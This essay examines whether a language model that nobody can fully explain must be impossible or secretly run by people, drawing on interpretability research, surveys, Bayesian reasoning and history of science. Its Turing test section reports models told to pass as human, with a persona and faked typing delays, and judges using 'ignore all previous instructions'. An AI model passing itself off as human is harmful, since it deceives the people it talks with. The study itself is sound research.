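# The argument from incomprehensibility: whether a machine that is hard to explain must be impossible or secretly run by people

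## What the argument says, and what is not understood about language models

The argument from incomprehensibility is that if someone cannot explain how a machine works, it must be impossible or secretly run by people. In artificial intelligence, the argument is mostly made about language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot can draft a letter or a sonnet in a few seconds. Someone who cannot see how a program could do that may conclude that it is not really doing it, or that a person is secretly writing the replies.

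The argument starts from the fact that how a large language model arrives at a given answer can't be fully explained by anyone, including the company that made it. Some products sold as artificial intelligence have also relied on people to do the work. Whether the argument holds depends on exactly which part nobody can explain, and whether that gap is evidence that the machine is impossible or secretly run by people.

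### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. This system seems to give fluent, relevant answers.
2. I cannot explain how a machine could give them.
3. If a machine really gave them, I could explain how.
4. Therefore no machine is really giving them.
5. Therefore either (a) the thing is impossible and the answers are not what they seem, or (b) people are producing the answers out of sight.

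People rarely state line 3. Bebbington (2021), in *I Don't Believe It!*, describes the general pattern, which logicians call the argument from incredulity, and supplies the same missing premise: if the thing were true, I should be able to imagine how. He judges that premise false, or at least not necessarily true. The argument depends on it, because the logic is otherwise valid. Anyone who accepts that a real machine would be explicable, and who finds this one inexplicable, has to conclude that it is not real.

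The argument can conclude that the machine is impossible or that people secretly run it. The first conclusion denies that the machine gives real answers, so what look like answers must be copied passages, staged demonstrations or luck. The second accepts that the answers are real but attributes them to people, which assumes that people could produce such answers at that speed and in that quantity. Evidence against one conclusion may not count against the other. If a chatbot correctly solves a new problem, that is evidence against the theory that it only copies, but a hidden mathematician could also have solved it.

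Both versions also confuse behaviour with mechanism. Behaviour is the outputs an observer can see a system give for particular inputs. Mechanism is the parts and steps inside the system that produce those outputs. A shopkeeper can establish that a pocket calculator multiplies correctly by working some sums on paper and comparing the answers. The check is just as reliable if the shopkeeper doesn't know how the calculator works.

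### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the unfinished sentence "The kettle is on the", the program first splits it into tokens, here probably one per word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a row of numbers for each token. In a large model, each row contains several thousand numbers. These rows are part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes.

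The rows then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each row some of the content of earlier rows, so that the row for the final "the" comes to carry information about the kettle. A second operation multiplies each row by more weights and applies a simple function to the result. The temporary numbers produced along the way are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the text.

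At the end the program turns the last row into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the score of token *i* is $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and "stove" scores 4, "hob" 3 and "table" 2. The formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text to get the next token. It repeats this until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit, and no step requires a person.

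The weights come from training. They start as random numbers, so the first predictions are noise. The training program takes a stretch of real text, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, $L = -\ln p$, which is large when *p* is small. Calculus then shows, for each weight *w*, which direction of change would lower the penalty, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

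$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Working systems use refinements of this rule and repeat it over enormous amounts of text.

*microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026), a post by one of OpenAI's founders, gives the complete algorithm for training and running such a model in 200 lines of Python, and describes everything else as "just efficiency". The example model is trained on 32,000 personal names and has a vocabulary of 27 tokens, the letters a to z plus a boundary marker (*Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a teaching page). It has 4,192 weights and trains in about a minute on a laptop. During training, its average penalty falls from about 3.3, the level for blind guessing among 27 options ($\ln 27 \approx 3.3$), to about 2.37. This corresponds to raising the typical probability it gives the right letter from 4% to 9%, which is enough for it to produce plausible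 names. Commercial chatbots add billions more weights, far more text, specialised hardware, and further training on example conversations and graded answers.

### What "nobody understands it" can mean

Researchers understand a language model's code and how it is trained, but not the method that the trained weights carry out. People who say that nobody understands language models may mean any of the three.

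Engineers know the code and the arithmetic completely, and anyone who has the weights can print every weight and activation. But a person cannot check a large model's arithmetic by hand. A model with 100 billion weights typically needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so at one operation a second, a single token would take more than six thousand years. Karpathy's little model uses the same kinds of operations, but working out one letter would take an afternoon.

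Researchers know the training procedure just as well, in the sense that they wrote it, can vary it and can teach it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that less than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand such code perfectly well. Yet even with access to the complete trained network, they write, "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog".

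The mystery is this missing account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also acknowledges that the company's own models acquire their strategies in training, and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the account researchers want would specify the network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, the plain-language outline that programmers often write before the real code. No such outline ever existed for a language model, because nobody wrote its method. Training kept whatever numbers lowered the penalty, and the penalty did not depend on whether the result was readable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrows a phrase from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that these systems "are grown more than they are built".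 People choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the particular mechanisms emerge during training.

There may also be no short explanation of how a language model works. Lillicrap and Kording point out that three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways. Nobody has managed to reduce strong play at Go to a short list of rules, and they suspect that any such list would leave out a great deal that matters. They think ordinary knowledge is more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that one in a famous song is red, and no short formula produces all these facts. This is a conjecture, and they grant that a trained network may one day prove intelligible. It also concerns descriptions of a whole network. Explaining how a model does one particular thing is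 a smaller task, and researchers have since had some success with it.

### Knowing every operation without knowing why it works

Someone can know every step of a process and still lack an explanation of it. A famous example is a few lines of code in the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*, which had to calculate $1/\sqrt{x}$ repeatedly to work out how light falls on surfaces. The code takes the 32 bits that store *x*, treats them as a whole number, shifts them one place to the right (which halves the number), subtracts the result from 1,597,463,007, treats the bits as a fractional number again, and applies one routine correction. For *x* = 0.15625, the subtraction gives about 2.61 and the correction brings it to 2.525, close to the true value of 2.530. The programmer's comment beside the subtraction is an expletive and a question mark, with no explanation of why it works.

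A reader can carry out each of these operations with a pencil and confirm the answer without knowing why it is right. The method works because the bits of a stored number, read as a whole number, approximate a scaled and shifted version of its logarithm. The logarithm of $1/\sqrt{x}$ is minus half the logarithm of *x*, so the routine can approximate it by halving and subtracting, with the strange constant correcting for the scaling and shifting. The routine ran on players' computers even though it is still unclear how Greg Walsh, the engineer who devised the constant, settled on that exact value.

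A large language model contains billions of constants, called weights, and no engineer picked any of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, which is software in the form a computer runs, without the programmer's variable names and comments. The network's architecture corresponds to the processor, and the activations to the contents of memory. He points out that an instruction such as "y = x + 5" means nothing until one knows what x and y stand for, and a person who takes apart a compiled program has to work that out. The comparison offers some hope, since people do eventually make sense of very large compiled programs. But people designed those programs with readable variables in mind, which is not true of a trained network.

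More data about a machine does not guarantee an explanation of it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard tools of brain research to the chip from an old Atari games console. The researchers had a perfect wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that recorded the state of every one. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few transistors stopped only one game when disabled. These carry out simple functions, such as addition, that different games use differently, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. The tools did not recover the good explanation that undergraduates already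 learn, which describes the chip in terms of registers, instructions and an arithmetic unit. A failure to explain a machine can therefore reflect the state of the tools, even when the machine is ordinary and every fact about it is available.

### Whose failure the argument cites

Almost anyone can say "I cannot explain how," and the argument changes a good deal depending on who says it. According to Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the relevant elements of the process. Beisbart objects that "relevant elements" is vague, because one can count a climate simulation as a single calculation or as billions. He prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, based on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why the outcomes arise. Humphreys's definition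 is still useful for the argument from incomprehensibility because it specifies who lacks the knowledge.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. These correspond quite well to the difficulties different people have in explaining a language model. A layperson who cannot explain how a chatbot produces sentences mostly lacks the technical background. This is weak evidence of anything, since the loop of scoring and drawing tokens is public and other people can explain it. An engineer who builds products on top of a model knows the loop and the training procedure but cannot explain the method inside the weights. If the model belongs to another company, secrecy adds to the difficulty by preventing the engineer from inspecting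 the weights at all.

The argument sounds much better when it cites a whole field's failure to explain something rather than one person's. Bebbington describes the same move in the dispute over intelligent design. The biochemist Michael Behe argued that undirected evolution could not have produced the bacterial flagellum, a tiny rotating tail. Defenders of this kind of argument can answer the charge of personal incredulity by saying that biology as a whole has failed to find an explanation. For language models, the unstated premise is that if a machine really gave these answers, the experts could explain how. That would have been sensible to believe for most of the history of technology. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding essentially unprecedented, and observes that ordinary software does what it does because a person specifically programmed it to.

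The premise fails for trained networks, and experts can say why. Their training procedure produces working weights but no explanation of them, so we should expect a system that works and that nobody can explain. Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, applies Humphreys's idea to AI and points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense, and that much of what happens in a person's brain is inaccessible to that person. Few people conclude from this that somebody else must be doing the thinking.

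Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, only secrecy could conceal a human worker. A researcher who has a model's weights can run it on a machine with no network connection and watch every number change, so nobody could be secretly writing the output, even though the method inside the weights is unexplained. A customer of a closed service sees only the text on a screen. The customer could not use a theory of neural networks to find out whether a person wrote it, because that depends on how the company runs the service.

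## Why an unexplained machine seems impossible or fake

Every day, people accept machines they cannot explain. Few of those who flush a toilet could say what makes the bowl empty, yet hardly any of them suspect that a hidden person is operating it. This should refute line 3 of the argument, which holds that if a machine really gave these answers, I could explain how. One reason people still accept line 3 may be that most of them think they could explain how a toilet works.

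### Overrating what one can explain

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this kind of confidence in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, in which each step had to lead to the next. Next, they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

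Participants claimed less understanding after trying to explain than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil named the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The cylinder lock on an ordinary front door is a good place to feel it. Someone may begin confidently that the key pushes up some pins and the barrel turns, and then get stuck on why the wrong key, which also pushes up the pins, does not open the door. (Each pin consists of two pieces, and only the right key lifts every join exactly to the edge of the barrel.)

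People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, a difference that general boastfulness would not produce. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), which studied the illusion in children from kindergarten to fourth grade, also describes adults as much more accurate judges of what they know about facts, narratives and procedures than about mechanisms.

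*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers the better explanation that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. English uses the same words for both. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A person who has operated locks for forty years can easily mistake that skill for an understanding of locks.

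People also rely on what others know. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes everyday understanding as a set of rough expectations, supplemented by a division of mental labour. I may not know what the pins in a lock do, but a locksmith does, and that is usually good enough. With a language model, people can rely on experts only up to a point, because no expert can explain the method that the trained weights carry out.

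The experiments with zips and can openers did not involve chatbots, so their connection to the argument from incomprehensibility is an inference, though a plausible one. Someone who believes they understand the other machines in the house will see the chatbot as a strange exception and may decide that something is wrong with it. If they first had to write out how the lock works, they might notice that they have long been happy to live with machines they can't explain.

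### What people think happens inside a chatbot

Many people have an explanation of how chatbots work, but it is wrong. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked 2,301 US adults what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If each person chose one answer, only 34% chose anything else, including the correct answer, so the belief that a hidden person writes the replies can't have been the most common.

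Both popular theories still rely partly on people, because someone has to write a script and a person most likely put the exact answer in the database. About two-thirds of the respondents therefore explained the chatbot by work finished before the user typed anything. These are sensible guesses for anyone who has used a search engine or a telephone menu.

The theory that the machine looks up answers people wrote in advance fails when a user asks for a limerick about her own dentist and his broken kettle and gets one in two seconds, since nobody could have stored it. She can then give up the idea that a person composed the answer, or keep it and conclude that someone must be writing the limericks now. The survey did not test whether people reason this way, but it would explain how a person could move from a theory about databases to a suspicion of hidden staff.

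A slightly newer survey addresses the same beliefs less directly. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about generative AI, meaning programs that create text, images or music. Of these adults, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed, and the rest did neither. This result is hard to interpret because the statement can be read in two ways. People who agree may mean that a chatbot waits for a request before it writes anything, which is true of an ordinary chatbot, or that people specify the answers, which is false.

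In the same survey, only 24.5% agreed that generative AI systems are transparent about how they produce content, and 46% disagreed. People who think they aren't getting a clear account of where the answers come from have a motive to supply their own.

### Telling a person from a program

Someone who suspects a hidden worker often has little to go on except an impression that the replies sound human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested how reliable such impressions are, using a version of the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to pick the person. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from an online research platform, and analysed 1,023 games.

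Some of the language models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received a character to play, a nerdy and introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves off full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows handwritten rules. A judge who guessed at random would choose the program half the time.

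| Program | Instructed to play the character | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real people it was up against when it used the persona, but lost most of its games without it. The model's weights were identical, so whether a judge thinks a person is typing depends heavily on style, which a chatbot's operator can change with a paragraph of instructions. The program also imitated typing by waiting before each reply for about a third of a second per character of its message. This delay removed a clue available to users of ordinary chatbots, which can produce a page of text faster than anyone types.

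The judges' reasons were mostly about how their partner conversed. Linguistic style came up in 27% of the reasons, such as "they had a typo", and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many judges could cite only a feeling, such as "can just tell". Judges asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The more successful judges typed something bizarre to see what would happen, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Knowing a lot about language models or using chatbots often did not consistently help.

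The games in which judges chose ELIZA as the human show the argument from incomprehensibility most clearly. When Jones and Bergen looked at the conversations, they found that many of these judges had chosen ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". The judge saw behavior that did not fit their idea of what a machine can do and concluded that a person was responsible. The conclusion was false, because ELIZA was a set of rules that a programmer could explain in full.

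*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a more recent test with similar results in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 completed games, judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, but the results don't show that judges could do it.

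These judges knew that exactly one of their two partners was a person. A chatbot company's customer doesn't know how often, if ever, the company has people write the replies, so the judges' percentages don't apply to customers. But a customer's certainty that a person wrote a message is still weak evidence, because it is based on the message's style, and a program can write in that style too.

### From "I cannot imagine how" to "it cannot be"

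The argument from incredulity draws a conclusion about the world from what the speaker can't imagine. It persuades partly because "I can't imagine it" covers two different situations. Nobody can imagine a married bachelor, because a bachelor is by definition unmarried, and that contradiction shows that there are none. A person who can't imagine a machine writing a sonnet usually hasn't found a contradiction, but has tried to picture how the machine would do it and run out of ideas.

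The standard example comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), in which a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam about Holland. The ambassador said that water there sometimes became so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the earlier strange stories because the ambassador seemed a sober and honest man, "but now I am sure you lie". He inferred fraud because he had no idea how water could turn solid, and people who decide that a chatbot must have a staff of typists make the same inference.

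Locke tells the story in a chapter on probability, and he is fairly gentle with the king. He thinks belief in a report should depend on how well it fits one's own experience, and on how many witnesses there are, how honest they are, and whether they have an interest in lying. AI companies have such an interest, because they profit when people believe their products work, so a buyer can reasonably discount their claims. By Locke's standard, better witnesses are people with nothing to sell, such as academics who download a published model and run it on their own computers.

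In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly", because frost resembled nothing in his experience and he was right to ask for very strong testimony. His experience could not have helped him guess that water freezes, since water hardens suddenly at the freezing point instead of stiffening gradually as it cools. A sensible person from a warm country who reasoned by analogy would get the wrong answer.

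But Hume allows the prince only to doubt reports of frost, not to be certain they are false. In a note, he explains that frost is outside the experience of the people of Sumatra but doesn't contradict it. They have always seen liquid water in their own climate, but "they never saw water in Muscovy during the winter", so they cannot be positive about what happens to it there.

Most people's experience of software is like this. They have used spreadsheets, cash machines and telephone menus, all of which do what some programmer spelled out. They have not watched what happens when a training program adjusts billions of weights over an enormous amount of text. Their experience gives them a good reason to want strong evidence before they believe in a machine that writes sonnets. It cannot tell them that such a machine is impossible, because it comes from a different climate. (The comparison isn't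 perfect. The king doubted a report of something he had never seen, while a chatbot's user has the sonnet on the screen and doubts where it came from.)

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett accused his own profession of the same mistake. He called it Philosophers' Syndrome, "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". One of his targets was Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Most people feel certain that Mary will learn something new when she first sees a ripe tomato, and Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones.

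Dennett objected that these people have not imagined what the story asks them to. Nobody can picture knowing *every* physical fact about colour, so they picture someone who knows a great deal. They correctly notice that this person would be surprised by the tomato, and mistake that for a discovery about Mary. In Dennett's own version, her captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana, and she spots the trick at once because she already knows how blue would affect her. Many philosophers think Dennett is wrong about Mary, but his point about imagination doesn't depend on his being right about her.

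A person who hears that a chatbot works by predicting the next word is likely to picture the three suggestions above a phone's keyboard, and to feel certain that nothing of that kind could explain a joke or fix a program. They may be right about the keyboard, but nobody can hold a model with 100 billion weights in their head, so they have imagined a much smaller machine. Their feeling of impossibility came from that picture, which leaves open whether the large model can do what its makers claim. A missing explanation can be evidence against a claim, but only if there is reason to expect that someone would have found one by now.

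### Giving the machine too much credit

The same gap in understanding leads other people to the opposite mistake. They notice that the chatbot consoles them as a friend would, can't explain how a mere program could do that, and conclude that it is more than a program and must have feelings. This argument also needs line 3, because it assumes that if a mere program had written the words, I could explain how.

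*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how ignorance affects people's reactions to AI. In one study, 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population took a 25-question test of their knowledge about AI. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems to conjure answers out of thin air". Another statement compared the inner workings of AI to a magic show.

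People who knew less about AI found it more magical. Ten fewer correct answers on the test corresponded to a rating about 0.9 points higher. These people were also keener to have an AI rather than a person do jobs such as inventing a recipe or thinking up a funny story. The researchers suggest that when people who know little about AI see it do something that seems to need a human quality, such as judging whether a joke is funny, they credit it with that quality, here a sense of humour. A later study supports this explanation. When the tasks did not seem to need anything distinctively human, people with higher scores were instead more willing to use AI.

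People can find AI magical and still doubt that it can do very much. In another study, of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues also asked whether an AI could compose a song, write a news article, drive a car and so on. Those who knew less again found AI more magical, but they rated it as less capable and feared it more. The link with capability was weak: test scores accounted for only about 2% of the differences between people's ratings, against about 11% for the sense of magic in the representative sample. Even so, the result goes against the idea that ignorance makes people overestimate AI, though the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of the research for marketers, warns that talk of magic may have that effect.

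This may be why incredulity and credulity are so hard to separate. A stage magician's audience is amazed but knows there is a trick. These studies did not test whether people who find AI magical also suspect a trick.

People can overestimate a machine even when it is easy to explain. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum introduced in 1966, follows simple rules, yet people have attributed human qualities to it ever since, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. This can happen whenever a user doesn't know the rules or doesn't think about them while reading the replies.

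Wrong theories of how a machine works can also make people trust it too much. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database has some reason to think the answers are correct, since somebody presumably checked them before adding them. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 26% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI can distinguish what is true from what is false, and 18% agreed that with a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth. But a language model draws each token from a list of probabilities, and a false sentence can easily be probable.

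## When a missing explanation counts as evidence

Suppose a large metal box at a fair sorts coins. People pour change in at the top, and a few seconds later the coins drop into separate trays. The owner says a mechanism does the sorting, but one visitor suspects there is a man inside. She has looked at the box from every side and can't describe a mechanism that fits its size, speed and noise. Her failure is some evidence for the man, but how much depends on how likely she was to fail if there really is a mechanism.

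### How much a failure to explain is worth

Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. If *F* is the hypothesis that the box is faked, *R* the hypothesis that it is real, and *E* the visitor's failure to explain it, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

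The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, the odds that the box is faked once she has taken her failure to explain it into account. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds she gave before she tried to explain it. The last is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable her failure is if the box is faked than if it is real.

Say that she starts out 10% sure the box is faked, and that she knows nothing about machinery. She would fail to explain a real coin sorter with probability 0.95. She would fail with probability 0.99 if there were a man inside, since even then she might think up a mechanism that happened to fit. Her posterior odds are

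$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 0.116$$

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 10.4%. Her estimate has hardly changed, and it shouldn't have, because she would almost certainly have been baffled either way.

Now suppose the visitor has built coin sorters for twenty years. She would fail to explain a real one with probability only 0.05, and a fake with probability 0.99 as before:

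$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.99}{0.05} = 2.2$$

This is a probability of about 69%. Both visitors would say "I can't explain how it works", but only the second has learned much from the experience.

The specialist's conclusion also depends on her prior. If she had begun at 1%, the same failure would have brought her to about 17%, and if she had begun at 50%, to about 95%. For a commercial product, a sensible prior depends on how often companies selling similar products have concealed workers.

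After the first few laypeople fail to explain the box, further failures add almost no evidence of fakery, because they all fail for the same reason, which is that none of them knows how coin sorters work. If a hundred laypeople's failures were independent, multiplying the ratio 0.99/0.95 by itself a hundred times would raise the probability of fakery to 87%, but the shared cause makes that calculation invalid. The same goes for a thousand people online who agree that they can't see how a chatbot does it.

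Even a specialist's failure to explain a language model is only weak evidence that the model is fake, because no expert can fully explain a real one. If an expert would fail with probability 0.98 for a real model and 0.99 for a fake, the failure raises a 10% suspicion of fakery to 10.1%. Other failures would be stronger evidence. A company that runs its own model ought to be able to say which computers it runs on and roughly what they cost, so if its engineers cannot, a customer has some reason to worry.

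### Knowing that it works and knowing how

The visitor can check whether the box sorts coins by looking in the trays, without explaining how it works. Medicine has argued more than most fields about the difference between whether something works and how it works, because doctors often have to choose a treatment before anyone can explain it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could see that it relieved headaches. The pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

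The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that doctors normally need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. They need evidence that the first makes a difference to how often the second occurs, and evidence that some mechanism connects them. This is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. For example, people with yellow-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. Anyone who blamed the stains would soon start to doubt that explanation if they looked for a way that stained fingers could affect the lungs.

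The thesis describes doctors' behavior rather well in some episodes of medical history. In May 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made the staff of a maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution after dissecting corpses. The share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Semmelweis blamed particles from the corpses, but this did not fit the medical theories of the day, and many doctors rejected his conclusion. Germ theory supplied an acceptable mechanism decades later. The thesis looks worse as advice, since the mothers would have been better off with doctors who trusted the figures.

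Critics, among them Jeremy Howick in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), reply that a good comparative trial can be enough by itself, and that plausible mechanisms often mislead. In the classic example, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. The mechanism seemed obvious, so they prescribed the drugs. Researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo and reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 taking the placebo.

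Defenders of the thesis have answered that it requires less than its critics suppose. The philosopher Phyllis Illari pointed out in 2011 that one can have evidence that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. A large randomised trial can provide such evidence. Chance alone decides who gets the drug, so a big difference between the groups has few explanations other than the drug itself. On this reading, a doctor in 1950 had good evidence that some mechanism linked aspirin to pain relief.

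I find this version more plausible, but it doesn't support the argument from incomprehensibility. Even philosophers who ask for evidence of a mechanism don't claim that a treatment must be fake if nobody can describe how it works.

### A gap in knowledge and a conflict with it

Some objections about mechanism are much stronger than this. "Nobody knows how that could happen" can mean that existing knowledge leaves the possibility open, or that it rules it out. Critics said that both continental drift and homeopathy lacked a credible mechanism, but the objection deserved far more weight against homeopathy.

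Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, rock formations continue from one to the other, and fossils of the same small freshwater reptile, *Mesosaurus*, are found on both sides of an ocean it could hardly have swum across. Wegener was less convincing about what had moved the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak.

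Jeffreys was right about those forces, but his objection refuted only Wegener's mechanism. In the late 1920s the geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat makes the rock beneath the continents circulate slowly and carry them along. Most geologists accepted continental drift in the 1960s, when surveys of the sea floor found stripes of magnetised rock parallel to mid-ocean ridges. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. Matching stripes on either side of a ridge therefore indicate that new sea floor forms there and spreads outwards. Satellites can now measure the Atlantic widening by a few centimetres a year, though geophysicists still disagree about how much each force contributes to the movement.

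The lack of a mechanism probably wasn't the only reason geologists rejected continental drift, though it clearly gave opponents an objection. The historian Naomi Oreskes disputes this usual explanation in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999). She points out that geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them, and argues that American geologists resisted drift largely because it clashed with their theories and their ideas of good method.

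Jeffreys's stronger objection was that the Earth's interior is too rigid for continents to move through or over it. He had good evidence of rigidity, because certain earthquake waves that travel only through solids pass through the mantle, the thick layer of rock under the crust. But these waves stress the rock for only a few seconds at a time, and rock that is rigid over seconds can flow over millions of years. Like Hume's prince, Jeffreys had extended a rule from conditions he knew to conditions in which nobody had tested it.

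Homeopathy is in much deeper trouble. Homeopaths prepare many of their remedies by repeated dilution. A remedy labelled "30C" has gone through thirty rounds, and in each the maker mixes one part of the previous solution with ninety-nine parts of water or alcohol. If the maker starts with a mole of the active substance, about $6.0 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, and each time carries a hundredth of the solution forward, the number left in the final vial is on average

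$$6.0 \times 10^{23} \times \left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{30} = 6.0 \times 10^{-37}$$

A patient would have to take more than $10^{36}$ vials to expect to swallow one molecule. Some homeopaths reply that the water remembers the substance. But the bonds between water molecules rearrange in about a trillionth of a second, and the theory also requires the water to retain no trace of anything else it has touched.

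In 1950 nobody knew how aspirin worked, but nothing in chemistry suggested that it shouldn't. If a 30C homeopathic remedy works, chemists are badly wrong about something they have tested in an enormous number of experiments, so the prior odds that it works are tiny. Suppose they are one to a million. If a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. That raises the odds that the remedy works to only about 1 to 62,500, so the result is almost certainly a fluke. For an ordinary drug that started at even odds, the same result would raise the probability that it works to 94%.

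Repeated large trials could in principle overcome even such a low prior, so the results are still worth checking. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reviewed them in 2015 and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy worked for any health condition.

Some claims about computers contradict something well established. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A buyer can therefore dismiss a product that claims to do this without examining it. But no comparable proof shows that a program can't write a sonnet, and anyone who thinks one exists has to produce it. Without such a proof, being unable to explain how a chatbot works isn't evidence that it is impossible, just as aspirin relieved pain for decades before anyone could explain how.

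### How it could work and how it does

An explanation can remove a feeling of impossibility without being complete. The philosopher William Dray gave an example in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). A radio commentator at a baseball game says that a ball is going to hit high up on the fence, then announces that a fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high are baffled until they learn that the fielder climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform.

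Dray called this explaining how something was possible. The ladder removes the listeners' reason for thinking that the catch couldn't have happened, but it doesn't explain why the fielder tried for it or how he kept his balance. Philosophers of science such as Carl Craver now distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which describe the one that does. Holmes's circulating rock was a how-possibly explanation when he proposed it, because hardly anyone had evidence that rock moved that way.

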